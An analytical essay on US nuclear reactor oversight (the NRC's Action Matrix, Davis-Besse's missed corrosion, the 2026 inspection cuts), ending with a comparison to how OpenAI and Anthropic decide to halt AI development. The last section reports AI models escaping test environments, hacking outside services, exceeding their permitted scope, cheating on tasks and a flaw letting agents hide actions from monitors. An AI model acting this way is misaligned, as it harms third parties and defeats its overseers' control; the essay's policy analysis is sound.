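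The NRC might need a different route into the process today. If the flood and contactor findings were the plant's only open inputs, they would now put it in Column 3, which is not enough to enter the process. According to the forum post, the fire finding dates from 2012, after the plant had entered the process. The NRC would therefore have to rely on the fire or the flood as a significant operational event, which would probably not be difficult, given how much of the plant's safety equipment lost power.

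### Has the NRC ever put a plant in Column 5?

The NRC publishes quarterly lists of the plants in each column. Its *ROP Action Matrix Summary* lists no plants in Column 5 for the six quarters from the second quarter of 2000, when the ROP began, to the third quarter of 2001. Indian Point 2 in New York was in Column 4 throughout. The NRC kept the plant's Red finding open for longer than the minimum, which was then four quarters, but did not move the plant to Column 5.

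In *Nuclear Safety Imperfection*, Lochbaum (2015) reviewed the first 56 quarters of the ROP for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety. He lists Fort Calhoun and Davis-Besse as having spent 12 quarters each in Column 5, which seems to contradict the idea that the column has stayed empty. However, he explains in a note that the NRC had placed both plants in the IMC 0350 process, which UCS counts as equivalent to Column 5.

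UCS has a point, because in both cases the reactor is shut down and the NRC controls the restart. Its method is a reasonable way to measure how long serious safety problems kept plants shut, but not to count how often the NRC found a licensee's performance unacceptable. The NRC uses the IMC 0350 column for plants that its managers have reviewed and decided not to put in Column 5 for the time being, so counting them as Column 5 plants contradicts the managers' decision.

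Lochbaum's figure of 12 quarters for Fort Calhoun also doesn't fit the NRC's dates. The plant entered the IMC 0350 process in the last quarter of 2011, and the 56th quarter of the ROP ended in March 2014. That is only ten quarters, even counting both the first and the last. Counting from the shutdown in April 2011 gives 12, so Lochbaum may have included the months when the plant was closed but still under ordinary oversight.

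His article names no plants in Column 5 apart from these two. This suggests that the NRC placed no plant there in the first 14 years, although only the NRC's own quarterly lists could confirm it. For the following decade, *Reactor Performance* (2024), by Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, gives each reactor's average column up to the end of 2023. Fort Calhoun has the worst average, at 2.28, compared with 1.22 for all reactors. An average cannot show whether a plant was ever in Column 5, and this one depends on how the group scored time in the IMC 0350 process. For a reactor with 60 quarters of operation, scoring 12 of them as 5 instead of 4 would raise the average by 0.2.

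No plant is confirmed to have been in Column 5, but the record has not been completely checked. If the column has always been empty, that may be because the lower columns work and licensees repair or close failing plants before the NRC has to order it. It may also be because officials avoid a conclusion that would oblige them to issue an order. Fort Calhoun fits both explanations, because its reactor was already off and its owner agreed to keep it off. A plant whose owner insisted on running it after the NRC had lost confidence would be a harder test of the agency's willingness to use Column 5.

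## Whether the matrix detects decline in time

The NRC can use the Action Matrix on a failing plant only after someone has found a problem and graded it. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, this happened very late. In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, the steel cap bolted to the top of the reactor. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, only about 6 millimetres of stainless steel remained where there would normally be 165 millimetres of carbon steel. The stainless steel was a lining not designed to hold pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted.

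Davis-Besse had received only Green ratings since the ROP began in April 2000, GAO found in a 2004 investigation for Congress. Lochbaum (2014) notes in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* that the plant's ratings were still all Green for the first quarter of 2002, when FirstEnergy found the cavity. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC later graded the corrosion Red.

### The signs that never became findings

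The damage began when some of the nozzles, the tubes through which control rods pass into the vessel, cracked. Water leaked out, and the boric acid that operators add to it to control the nuclear reaction corroded the steel. An NRC inspection team concluded that this had gone on for at least four years.

NRC inspectors at the plant knew about several symptoms, according to GAO. Until mid-1998, the plant lost at most about 0.06 gallons of cooling water per minute through unlocated leaks. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mainly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. Boric acid fouled the air coolers in the containment building so often that workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid also clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters contained rust particles. During a refuelling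 shutdown in 2000, FirstEnergy photographed rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. One of its officials said he had shown the pictures to a resident inspector. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant.

None of these symptoms crossed a threshold. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon per minute of unidentified leakage, and the nozzle next to the cavity was leaking an estimated 0.025 gallons per minute, one fortieth of the limit. The performance indicator for leakage stayed Green. The limit dated from 1973 and reflected what plants could measure then, but it was far too high to reveal slow corrosion.

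The new oversight process also made the symptoms harder to see. Several inspection reports before 2000 had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust. Under the ROP, inspectors could report only issues that were more than minor, so they stopped mentioning them. The NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid corrosion, because inspectors rarely had time to use it.

Davis-Besse's good reputation led the NRC to inspect it less. The NRC's lessons-learned report, quoted in UCS's *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, found that the regional office gave priority to plants with known problems. In 1999, inspectors spent significantly fewer hours at Davis-Besse than at the region's other single-reactor plants, and some inspector posts stood empty for long periods. UCS describes a circle in which fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which then seemed to justify even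 fewer inspections. In March 2001, an NRC team reported that the plant's programmes for identifying and resolving problems were working properly. Seventeen months later, the NRC told FirstEnergy that it could not restart the reactor until it had corrected those programmes.

UCS goes further and argues that the plant "had to receive good grades" because the region could not handle another problem plant, but it has no direct evidence of this motive. GAO is more cautious and doubts that filling the vacancies would have been enough, because the inspectors who saw the symptoms did not understand them.

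The NRC complained to GAO that it has to rely on licensees for complete and accurate information. That is a fair point about the vessel head, because FirstEnergy's records wrongly indicated that workers had cleaned it in 2000. But inspectors knew about the problems with the air coolers and filters, so the complaint does not apply to them.

### The shutdown order that the NRC did not issue

In spring 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around some nozzles. Such a crack could make a nozzle break off and shoot out of the vessel. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection until Davis-Besse stopped for refuelling on 31 March 2002.

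The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down in such a case, so its staff used five safety principles from its guidance on licence changes. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five. On 21 November they sent the Commissioners a draft order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year.

About a week later, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February. Until then it would run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605 and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. GAO found no record of how the offer had changed the staff's view of the five principles. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing". The staff thought only the operator made a real difference, but they later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to add this job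 to the operator's regular duties. The NRC took a year to explain its decision to the company in writing.

The staff had also estimated the risk. They put the chance of a nozzle cracking and causing a loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 1 in 370:

Increase in core damage frequency = 1/50 × 1/370 = about 54 in a million per year

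On the NRC's scale for findings, an increase of this size is Yellow. It is also more than five times the level above which the agency would normally refuse to change a licence. For the seven-week delay alone, the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 5 in a million, although multiplying the yearly figure by 47/365 gives about 7 in a million. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also denied using this estimate, but it is the one in their written assessment. GAO's consultants criticised the estimate for leaving out corrosion and giving no margin of error. They thought the margin would have been so wide that the estimate was of questionable value.

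The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, was harsher. He reported in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, rejected most of this on behalf of the Commission, which he chaired. He wrote that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that the plant could safely run until 16 February, and that the cracks fell within the range they had predicted. He also thought it unfair to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about at the time. He accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures.

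Meserve was right that the staff had judged the cracks correctly. The corrosion is a weaker excuse. Nobody knew about the cavity, but the NRC had recognised in an internal memo in 1994 that leaking nozzles could corrode a vessel head. GAO could not settle the dispute over money because the NRC had not documented the key meetings. The two sides even disagreed about whether the NRC could have issued the order. The head of the reactor office told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue it because he lacked a legal basis. Meserve insisted that the basis clearly existed and that no senior staff member remembered hearing such doubts.

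### What the matrix missed and what officials decided

The seven-week delay was less serious than the failure to notice the corrosion for at least four years. The ROP had been in force for almost two of those years. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the vessel head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after 16 February, but warned that this preliminary estimate was very uncertain. At the low end of that range, waiting until 31 March, FirstEnergy's preferred date, would have left about two weeks to spare.

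Those two years count against the matrix. The NRC gave an all-Green plant routine inspection, as the matrix was designed to do, but the evidence that fed into it was wrong. The indicators could not detect a small leak, and the inspectors did not know what the acid and rust meant. The staffing choices, the accepted delay and the missing records were failures of discretion. But NRC officials also used their discretion when they asked for the nozzle inspection because of cracks at another plant. At the time, the matrix gave them no reason to worry about Davis-Besse.

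Davis-Besse did have a fixed rule for stopping the reactor. Its technical specifications allowed no leakage from the reactor vessel or its nozzles, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the licensee found any. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had leaked, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But the NRC staff thought they could not apply the rule without proof, which they could get only by shutting down the reactor. Even a strict trigger has little effect if nobody can check whether it has been met while the plant is running.

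GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to assess early signs of decline and that it write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC rejected both, saying it already had enough guidance and that looking for early signs in how a company runs its plant would come too close to managing the plant.

### Time spent in each column

Davis-Besse shows that a bad plant can look good in the matrix, but not how often this happens. The available figures for the whole fleet cover different periods and use different methods. RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026) gives the figure for 2025.

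| Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 (UCS) | Average per quarter | 80 reactors in Column 1, 17 in Column 2, 4 in Column 3, 2 in Column 4, none in Column 5 |
| 15 January 2014 (Lochbaum) | Count on one day | 21 reactors outside Column 1 |
| Late 2000 to late 2023 (Beyond Nuclear) | Average column of all operating reactors | 1.22 |
| 2025 (RTO Insider) | Annual assessment | 90 of 95 reactors in the top category |

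The share of reactors in Column 1 rose from about 78 percent in the first decade to 95 percent in 2025. Only two plants moved to Column 3 between 2016 and mid-2025, according to the NRC staff.

A good record has not reliably predicted a plant's future performance. UCS lists ten reactors that stayed in Column 1 throughout the ROP's first decade. Two of them, Pilgrim and one of the two reactors at Arkansas Nuclear One, were in Column 4 by 2015. By the end of 2023, only two reactors had an average column of exactly 1.00, and one of them, Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, started operating long after the ROP began.

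The matrix has worked better after a first sign of trouble. UCS, which is often critical of the NRC, considers Palo Verde in Arizona a success. The plant's owner dismissed its early problems as isolated occurrences, but the first coloured input triggered the extra inspections of Column 2, which found more problems. As the reactors moved through Columns 3 and 4, the owner replaced the plant's senior managers, and performance recovered. The NRC did not send extra inspectors to Davis-Besse because that plant never had a first coloured input.

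### Who finds the serious problems

In 2025 the NRC staff looked at how 84 greater-than-Green findings from 2015 to 2024 had come to light. They sorted them into two groups:

- About 65 percent (roughly 55 findings) revealed themselves, for example through a failure, or came from inspections after an event, follow-up of the licensee's event reports, or resident inspectors' yearly samples of how the plant handles its problems.
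- The other 35 percent (roughly 29) came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

The first group mixes problems nobody could miss with problems a resident inspector chose to examine, so it does not follow that 65 percent came to light only after something broke. Apart from the residents' samples, ten years of scheduled inspections of reactor equipment and engineering appear to have produced no finding worse than Green.

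This could mean that inspectors are looking in the wrong places, or that there is little left to find. The inspections could also be preventing serious findings, by catching faults while they are still Green or by encouraging licensees to fix them before the inspectors arrive. The review cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that, for reactor equipment, the matrix depends heavily on failures, events and the two inspectors who work at the site.

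### Better plants or weaker detection

The best evidence that plants have improved comes from events that are hard to overlook, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, which have roughly halved since the ROP's first years. The NRC also counts "accident sequence precursors", events or equipment faults that significantly raise the chance of core damage. Their yearly number has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, while the criteria for counting them have stayed much the same. This count depends partly on inspection, because some precursors are faults that somebody has to discover.

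Greater-than-Green indicators fell even further, with a yearly average 86 percent lower in 2015 to 2024 than in 2000 to 2014. The indicators are less informative because they were Green more than 99 percent of the time, according to a 2006 GAO investigation that UCS cites.

The Green findings show that detection matters too. The NRC separates self-revealed findings from those its inspectors identified. Self-revealed findings fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years, depending on which years are compared. Inspector-identified findings fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again until 2024. The staff attribute the 2020 low to the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on inspections, and the later rise to the recovery from it.

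Inspectors probably found fewer problems in 2020 because they inspected less during the pandemic. Reactors are unlikely to have become much safer that year and then worse as soon as inspections returned to normal. The NRC had also trained its inspectors in 2015 to apply the more-than-minor test more consistently, which influenced the number of findings too. That number can therefore change a great deal while the plants stay much the same.

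Both readings of the mostly Green fleet are therefore partly right. Plants have probably become safer, but judging by the findings alone would overstate the improvement. The NRC staff partly acknowledge this, and they relied less on Green findings than on the other trends when they proposed to cut inspections.

### Differences between regions

The NRC's four regional offices used to document very different numbers of Green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013. That year a GAO report, *Nuclear Power*, argued that analysing the differences could strengthen the NRC's oversight. After the 2015 training, the regions' numbers became more similar. But the NRC gave the training only once, and its staff expect the effect to fade as inspectors leave. The problem still came up in surveys and evaluations up to 2023.

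The regions differed much less in how many reactors they had outside Column 1. From 2000 to 2010, each had five or six on average, according to UCS. UCS suspects that the similar numbers reflect how many problem plants a region's inspectors could handle. It cites accounts from NRC insiders, including one that managers changed a proposed Yellow finding at a Midwestern plant to Green because no inspectors were free for the follow-up.

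These accounts deserve attention because Davis-Besse was in the Midwest and its region was short of inspectors. But the figures are weak statistical evidence. The regions oversaw between 21 and 32 reactors each, so the share outside Column 1 was between 19 and 25 percent everywhere, as one would also expect if plants were equally good across the country. Testing the idea would require comparing the number of available inspectors with the colours issued in each quarter, and UCS did not have that information.

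### The NRC's assessment of its own work

The NRC assesses the ROP every year. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that 12 of the 17 measures of the NRC's own performance were green, two were yellow and three were red. One of the red measures was the completion of routine inspections. The NRC blames most of the poor ratings on the government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 and expects them to recover in 2026. However, one of the yellow ratings was due to seven resident inspector offices being less than 90 percent staffed.

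The impressive result for 2025 therefore comes from a year when the NRC did not meet its own target for routine inspections. In July 2025 its inspectors also began checking only the minimum number of items in each area, instead of aiming for an average number as before. These facts make 2025 a poor year to compare with earlier ones, though neither shows that inspectors missed anything serious.

The self-assessment mostly measures whether the NRC carried out its programme, rather than whether the programme caught declining plants in time. The Commission had also let the staff suspend several related activities for 2024 and 2025, including the senior managers' annual meeting.

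### The 38 percent cut

On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved the largest change to the routine inspections since the ROP began. Together with the 2025 changes and a separate proposal on security, it would reduce them by 38 percent. The NRC staff had calculated the hours per year for a typical site with two reactors:

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
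| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Indicators, problem resolution and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

(The reductions come from dividing the hours, and two of them differ slightly from the NRC's own percentages.)

The staff mainly argued that the plants had improved much more than the inspections had shrunk. Routine inspection took about 2,165 hours a year in 2000, only 7 percent more than it has recently, while accident precursors and serious findings had fallen by more than half. The staff also found that some procedures overlapped and others rarely uncovered anything. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that plants now carry less risk, partly because of the emergency equipment they installed after the Fukushima accident. Chairman Nieh said the changes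 "right-size our oversight program" (NRC, 2026).

These are good reasons to review the inspections, but they do not justify the specific figure of 38. The staff admitted that they could not calculate how many hours the NRC needs to assess a plant properly. The improvement may also depend partly on the inspections, which would make it a poor reason to cut them.

The distribution of the cuts is harder to justify. In the review of 84 findings, the only scheduled specialist inspections that produced serious findings were in security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. The NRC is cutting all three by a larger percentage than reactor safety inspections. The staff answer that inspectors have found no significant problems in emergency preparedness that would require a yearly inspection, and that they can do some of the radiation work remotely. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor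 Oversight Process* (2026) also cites licensees' strong practices in all three areas.

The staff also proposed to abolish several procedures and move their most important parts into others. One covers flood protection, the subject of Yellow findings at Arkansas Nuclear One and Fort Calhoun. Inspectors will still be able to examine flood barriers when they check equipment or preparations for bad weather. Another is used to verify the performance indicators that licensees report. Inspectors using it had rarely found an error that changed a plant's column, but the matrix relies on those figures being correct.

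### What the Commission changed

One staff proposal was to abolish the team inspection of how licensees find and fix their problems, because none of the 12 White findings from that procedure over ten years had come from the team. The Commissioners kept the inspection but reduced its frequency from every two years to every three, with a smaller team and narrower scope.

The Commissioners cut engineering inspections more than the staff had asked. The staff wanted to replace 280 hours a year with an annual 175-hour inspection. The Commission made the inspection triennial, which lowers the average to about 58 hours a year, almost 80 percent below the old level. Weaver had suggested inspecting annually for two years before moving to every third year, but the decision does not include this transition. The staff's total of 1,245 hours assumed an annual inspection, so the final figure will depend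 on how many hours the surviving team inspection adds back. The NRC still gave the overall cut as 38 percent when it announced the decision.

The safeguards are as follows:

- Each site keeps at least two resident inspectors, who will get training for the work they take over from regional specialists.
- A regional office can send a special team if it suspects that a licensee is not dealing with its problems.
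- The staff must review the new engineering inspection after 24 months and assess the revised programme as a whole by December 2028.
- The staff may increase inspections again if they observe "a significant decline in safety performance".

The last safeguard is partly circular, because the NRC would have to rely on the reduced inspections to notice the decline. It would still see a rise in reactor shutdowns or accident precursors, but inspections are supposed to prevent those events.

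The staff raised some of the clearest objections in their own list of disadvantages. They warned that inspectors may miss hidden faults without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, and that the cut could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. Giving inspectors more freedom to choose what to examine could also bring back differences between regions. Region III, which was responsible for Davis-Besse, apparently raised the internal objection to the new more-than-minor test, since the sign-off sheet shows that it declined to concur. Both the test and the inspection cut reduce what inspectors put on record, and at Davis-Besse the signs of corrosion had stopped appearing in the reports.

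### How fewer inspections could hide a decline

The number of inputs can fall while the plants stay the same. Suppose the country's reactors develop 12 faults a year that the NRC would grade worse than Green if it knew about them. Failures reveal five of them. Inspectors find three of the other seven, and nobody finds the remaining four.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reveal themselves | 5 | 5 |
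| Faults that inspectors find | 3 | 2 |
| Total graded by the NRC | 8 | 7 |
| Faults that nobody finds | 4 | 5 |

The example assumes that inspectors find faults in proportion to the hours they spend, so a 38 percent cut in hours leaves them finding 1.9 faults. If the NRC is right that it is cutting the least useful hours, the number will fall by less. Either way, the matrix would show a slight improvement or no change, even though the plants are no safer.

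The real numbers are almost as small. The 84 findings amount to about eight a year, and chance alone could easily move that count up or down by three. Even by December 2028, the NRC will have trouble telling from the number of serious findings whether its inspectors are missing more.

The NRC could publish more useful data each year, such as how many serious faults revealed themselves and how many its inspectors found. In the example, the self-revealed share rises from 63 to 71 percent. The agency already estimates how long equipment faults lasted when it grades them, so it could also check whether they are lasting longer. If reactor shutdowns and accident precursors rose while findings fell, that would be a strong warning.

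The number of Green findings will not help detect decline, because the new screening test will reduce it regardless of what inspectors see. To correct for this, the staff would have to apply the new test to a sample of old findings. Comparing plants' columns before and after 2026 has a similar problem, because multiple White findings no longer put a plant in Column 3.

The most direct test would be to keep the old inspection hours at a few randomly chosen plants for several years and compare what inspectors find there with what they find elsewhere. Serious findings are so few that the comparison would have to include lesser problems that inspectors record the same way at both groups of plants. The Commission did not ask for such a trial in its decision.

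## How AI developers and governments decide on a halt

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, mostly under rules it had written. A reactor's owner can also shut it down voluntarily, but the NRC can order a shutdown and then control the restart. Governments are only beginning to acquire such powers over AI. The European Union has some of the strongest, and they mainly cover models already on the market.

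### What OpenAI's thresholds require

AI developers' safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections against them are ready. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists this commitment in its comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes its promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

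| Area | High threshold | What OpenAI must do at High | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Secure the model; protect it against misuse before release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | As above, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
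| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant | Secure the model | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model is Critical in any area, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this would let OpenAI resume work once it had specified the protections, even if it had not yet put them in place, although another part of the framework requires them to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. The framework also doesn't define "further development", which could mean training the same model, testing it or building its successor.

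Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement too. OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that would indicate a possible crossing. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results against other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and can ask for a deeper study. The group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board may reverse the decision. No step requires the agreement of anyone outside the company.

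OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The Action Matrix has no such clause, so the NRC does not shorten a plant's supplemental inspection when another company runs its reactor badly.

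### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to have a similar rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

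Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The reasoning is that if one careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, less careful companies will still build the dangerous models. Anthropic did not rule out pausing altogether, but Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

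In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more emphasis on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its goals for safety work and writes Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. The policy also includes industry-wide recommendations and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and says the new version is meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

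In April, Anthropic slightly strengthened its outside check with version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect part of the company's board, request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management a say in who examines the evidence, but a review cannot itself stop a training run.

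thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments could be relied on, since others had little reason to make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued more narrowly that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors accepted equivalent rules, it could have said so from the start, but the text had read as unconditional.

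The same commenter distinguished between a policy that is unclear about when the company will pause and a clear policy that the company may later change. Anthropic's old policy was the second kind, because it set out the conditions for pausing fairly well but did not stop the company from rewriting them when they became inconvenient. The NRC also relaxed its own thresholds in 2026, but a plant's owner could not have relaxed them.

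### The halts of 2026

Most of the halts below affected reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for the result. The last one affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

| Halt | What stopped | What prompted it | Did the company publish a trigger beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work on the Astra model that did not meet new security controls | Tests suggesting that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Yes, the Critical threshold |
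| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | A security breach by its models, and the evidence about Astra | Only for Astra's capabilities |
| Anthropic, several weeks, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Concerns about alignment and security | None identified |
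| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Only for pausing the activity concerned |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed to stay reliably within its permitted scope in tests | A general rule on safeguards, but no published score |
| Anthropic, six weeks, reported by 1 December | Pretraining of new advanced models | According to Anthropic, not a safety incident | None identified |

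The August restrictions on Astra came closest to a halt under a fixed rule. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It moved much faster than the NRC, which allows 255 days to decide the colour of a finding. But OpenAI paused only the development work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access.

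This is compatible with the framework, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and the framework requires extra protection, not a complete stop, for a model that might become Critical. OpenAI could also argue that it had now specified the controls the rule required. A sceptic could reply that a company can always avoid the full halt if it writes the required standard within a day of needing it. Still, the partial halt had a real effect, since a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems eleven days later.

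OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, apparently while the old version still applied, so OpenAI first needed its rules for that level while they were incomplete.

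OpenAI paused RL training because its models had broken out of a controlled test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company relied on its own judgement, because its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for what a model can do but does not specify a halt after a model has done something harmful. If safeguards turn out not to work as expected, OpenAI undertakes to check the information and review the safeguards.

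OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, describes how the company detects, investigates, mitigates and reports critical safety incidents. It also has risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

After the July incident, OpenAI published a small but fairly precise stopping rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An automated monitor watches what models do during training and testing with tools, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to send the alert, so a model could continue for about an hour before being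 paused.

This rule resembles a reactor's technical specifications more than the Action Matrix, because it concerns one fault and has a deadline. It would have covered the September incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. But OpenAI went much further than the rule required and stopped training its most capable models altogether.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also combined a rule with judgement. The framework forbids the release of a High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Astra as needing more time to meet the company's safety standards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) gives a more specific reason, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The framework mentions this kind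 of behaviour as a concern but sets no failure rate above which OpenAI must cancel a release.

Anthropic announced its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about a month after disclosing that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed pretraining by six weeks, independently of any safety incidents, so that delay may have been more a choice about the pace of development than a response to a particular danger.

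Developers' frameworks centred on capability thresholds, but only one of the six halts followed mainly from a threshold the company had already published. Most halts in 2026 happened because a model had misbehaved or the company wanted more time.

### What allowed the work to resume

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, and restarted the work piece by piece in August. It gave priority to safety research when it moved Astra's workloads to the new systems. OpenAI restarted the largest RL run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place.

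Four days later, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and, in the same announcement, cited test results to conclude that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

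These are large improvements, although Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the forbidden requests, which other safeguards would then have to catch. OpenAI did not state in advance what result would have kept Astra off the market, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether 85 percent would also have been enough.

In September, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape their isolated environments. Some found previously unknown software flaws, broke out and reached the live internet, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted training on 1 October. It had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though harder routes may have remained.

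The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so the public heard about it three weeks late. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

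When the NRC oversees the restart of a closed reactor, its panel writes the checklist and its inspectors confirm the repairs. In September, OpenAI itself decided what it had to fix and whether it had fixed it. The company probably knows its systems better than any outsider could after a short visit, and its tests did reveal serious flaws. But it was losing time to competitors during the pause.

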